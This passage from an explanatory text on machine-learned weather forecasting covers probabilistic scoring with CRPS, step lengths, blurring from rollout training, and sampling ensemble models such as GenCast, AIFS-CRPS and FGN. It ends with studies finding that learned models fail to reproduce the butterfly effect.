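Squared error favours the value that will not occur. CRPS favours the forecast that matches the real range of outcomes. (For the random draws, the squared error is that of a single draw.)

In a small ensemble, the formula above penalises even a perfect forecast, because the second average includes each member's zero distance from itself. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) uses a "fair" version that leaves those zeros out, which makes it possible to train a network with only two samples per example. But if one of the two members equals the outcome, the fair score is zero wherever the other member lies. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) avoids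 this by mixing in 5% of the ordinary score.

CRPS normally applies to one quantity at one time, so, like quantile forecasts, it doesn't measure how the steps are correlated. All three correlations in the gas example give the same CRPS for each day. To test the paths, the forecaster has to score something that combines the steps, such as the two-day total.

### Long steps in weather forecasting

Machine-learned weather models are the largest test of these ideas. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A network takes the state of the whole atmosphere, often at two successive times, and predicts the state one step later. The step is usually six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes.

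Pangu-Weather, an early model of this kind, reduces the number of passes by using four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A forecast uses the longest steps that fit and fills the remainder with shorter ones. A 56-hour forecast takes five passes instead of 56: two of 24 hours, one of 6 hours and two of 1 hour. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) explains that the developers intended the shorter steps only for filling gaps, because accuracy falls as the step gets shorter.

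Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, ran each network on its own to measure how long forecasts stay skilful at different step lengths. They compared the forecast and actual heights of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere, and counted a forecast as skilful while its departures from normal had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. Forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps and 2.0 days with one-hour steps.

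Feedback is an obvious explanation, since the one-hour network had already run 48 times by then. Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose another. Data taken once a day leave out fast, small-scale motions, where errors in the real atmosphere grow fastest. A network trained on such data can learn the average effect of these motions on larger ones without reproducing their rapid error growth. The Pangu-Weather comparison can't separate the two explanations, because a shorter step both increases the number of passes and adds fast motions to the data.

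### Multi-step training and blurred maps

Google DeepMind's GraphCast keeps the six-hour step and is trained on rollouts. According to Selz and Craig, these rollouts cover three days, or 12 steps. This training makes the forecasts smoother, as does other rollout training on squared error. A storm's position is nearly certain six hours ahead, but three days ahead the storm could be in several places, and the forecast with the lowest squared error is a weak, wide storm that covers them all.

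Price and colleagues compared GraphCast with an ensemble of sharp forecasts for Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GraphCast's map looked like the ensemble's average, and both were blurrier 15 days ahead than one day ahead.

Blurring also distorts quantities computed from the forecast. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or from the west, the average wind vector is zero, even though the speed is 10 metres per second in either case. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low for this reason. Computing the speed in each ensemble member and then averaging the speeds avoids the problem.

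Running a blurred model from many slightly different starting points does not produce a good ensemble. When Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, the forecasts were consistently overconfident and had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for only 27% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time.

### Weather models that sample

The newer models generate a random draw at every step, as in the procedure at the start of this section. Three influential designs differ in where the randomness enters:

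| Model | Step | Steps in 15 days | Source of randomness | Longest rollout in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 12 hours | 30 | A map of pure noise, refined into the next state | One step |
| AIFS-CRPS | 6 hours | 60 | Separate noise at each point of an internal grid | 72 hours |
| FGN | 6 hours | 60 | 32 random numbers shared by the whole globe | 48 hours |

GenCast is a diffusion model, so it needs many network passes for each step. It learns the distribution of the next state given the previous two. Although it never trains on a rollout, the forecasts in its ensemble stay sharp for all 15 days. In a test on 2019 weather, 50-member GenCast ensembles had a significantly lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The average of GenCast's members also had an error at least as low as ECMWF's average on 96% of the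 combinations.

AIFS-CRPS, from ECMWF, needs only one pass per step. Training runs two or four ensemble members forward from the same state and scores them with the almost fair CRPS. Rollout training doesn't blur the maps in this case, because members that disagree about a storm's position can each keep a sharp storm. Lang and colleagues report scores 5% to 20% better than the physics-based ensemble for most variables above the surface. The model did worse in the stratosphere, which was given little weight in the loss. For total rainfall, the higher-resolution version was better for about eight days and worse after that.

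Small-scale noise slowly built up in forecasts from the first version of AIFS-CRPS. The network predicts a change and adds it to the previous state, so to move a storm it has to subtract the storm exactly from its old position. Small mistakes leave residues that carry over to the next step, just as old errors carry over when a level forecast is made by summing predicted changes. Lang and colleagues prevented most of this noise by smoothing the previous state to a grid of about 300 kilometres before adding the predicted change. The network then has to generate the fine detail again at each step, so old residues can't build up.

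FGN, from Google DeepMind, consists of four networks trained separately from different random starting points. Each produces 14 members of a 56-member ensemble, so the spread reflects some of the uncertainty about the model as well as the weather. In tests on data from 2023, FGN's CRPS was 6.5% lower than GenCast's on average, and its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks three to five days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's forecasts made a day later. FGN produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, eight times faster than GenCast.

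FGN's training loss scores each place and variable separately, so a low loss does not guarantee realistic maps. A separate random model for each town could have a perfect CRPS everywhere and still forecast a heatwave in one town and frost in the next. To test this, Alet and colleagues scored averages and maximums over regions of 120 to 3,800 kilometres, the spatial equivalent of scoring the two-day total. FGN improved on GenCast by 8.7% for the averages and 7.5% for the maximums. Alet and colleagues suggest that the shared random numbers are responsible. With only 32 numbers to vary about 87 million outputs, the network can hardly change one town's weather without changing its neighbours' in a related way.

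The results do not show that one step length is always best. A version of FGN with 12-hour steps tracked cyclones less accurately than the six-hour version, even though it needed half as many iterations. Part of the gap arose because the software that locates cyclones in the forecasts works better on six-hourly maps. Training a model to predict distributions also does not guarantee stable rollouts. One of the FGN networks produced several unstable forecasts on validation data, and Alet and colleagues had to retrain it from a different starting point.

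### Operational systems

ECMWF put a 51-member ensemble version of AIFS into daily operation on 1 July 2025, alongside the physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded the system to version 2 on 12 May 2026, replacing the almost fair CRPS with a loss that covers several spatial scales (ECMWF, *aifs ens 2.0*). Such a loss can penalise unrealistic regional patterns that a point-by-point score would miss.

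Google added WeatherNext 3 to Search and Maps in September 2026, according to its announcement, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*. The research paper, *WeatherNext 3*, describes hourly forecasts with surface variables on a 0.1-degree grid, versus 0.25 degrees for GenCast and FGN. The model also takes in recent satellite data directly, which addresses error in the starting state rather than the error that iteration adds.

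ECMWF has returned to long steps for longer forecasts. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental ensemble that forecasts six weeks ahead in 24-hour steps, partly to limit the accumulation of errors. Six weeks takes 42 of these steps, compared with 168 six-hour steps. The new system matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth and has smaller systematic errors. The longer step may not fully explain these results, because the system also has a coarser grid and more data on the stratosphere than the 15-day model.

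ECMWF's forecast for Christmas week 2026, made four weeks ahead, shows most of Europe about 1°C warmer than normal. ECMWF cautions that such a forecast indicates a shift in the odds. Almost all the information in the starting state is lost by then, so a detailed map of that week's storms would show just one of a very wide range of possible outcomes.

### The missing growth of tiny errors

A realistic ensemble should also spread at the right speed. In physics-based simulations, a tiny error grows rapidly in storm clouds within hours, spreads to larger scales and eventually changes weather worldwide. Smaller initial errors grow faster at first, which creates the kind of fixed limit described in the section on chaos. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, a stronger property than the constant exponential growth that a single Lyapunov exponent describes.

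In 2023, Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Their 2026 study tested six learned models, including GraphCast and GenCast, with initial errors a thousand times smaller than those in real forecasts. In the most detailed physics-based simulation, the variance between ensemble members grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model from Microsoft, showed no fast growth. Their forecasts implied that ever better measurements could extend predictability indefinitely, while the physics-based model indicated a limit of 12 to 13 days.

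Some of the other models showed fast growth, but for the wrong reason. The spread was even across the map instead of appearing where it rained. In two of the models, the spread vanished when Selz and Craig ran them on ordinary processors, which make smaller rounding errors than graphics processors.

Selz and Craig suspect that the training data cause this failure. The reconstructed weather states contain errors about a thousand times larger than the ones Selz and Craig tested, so a network can't learn from these states how such tiny errors behave. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same failure in networks trained on simulated weather, where the recorded states are exact, which suggests that measurement error isn't the main cause. They point instead to the missing small scales.

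They tested this on a version of the Lorenz-96 system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables showed no butterfly effect. Networks with the same design and squared-error loss, but trained on all the variables at short time steps, showed something like it, so a loss that favours averages can't be the main cause either. However, these networks' errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times larger. Pangu-Weather also came closer to showing the effect as its time step shortened, although the one-hour version produced more small-scale variation than is physically possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it reproduces the real effect.

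Training on distributions has not clearly solved the problem. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined GenCast, ECMWF's operational AIFS ensemble, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network. At scales of 4,000 kilometres or more, the spread of all four grew realistically. At 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread and never caught up. The other three started with about the right spread at that scale, which left little room for fast growth to appear. All the results come from forecasts started on one date, 26 June 2021, which Selz and Craig also used.

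Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect harms everyday forecasts. Today's starting errors are large enough to grow directly at the scale of weather systems, and the learned models reproduce that growth well. The effect would start to dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. It may matter sooner in rare situations, such as large thunderstorm outbreaks over North America, where small-scale errors can spoil forecasts far downstream. The learned models can't reliably show how far better observations would extend forecasts, since several of them show no limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted.
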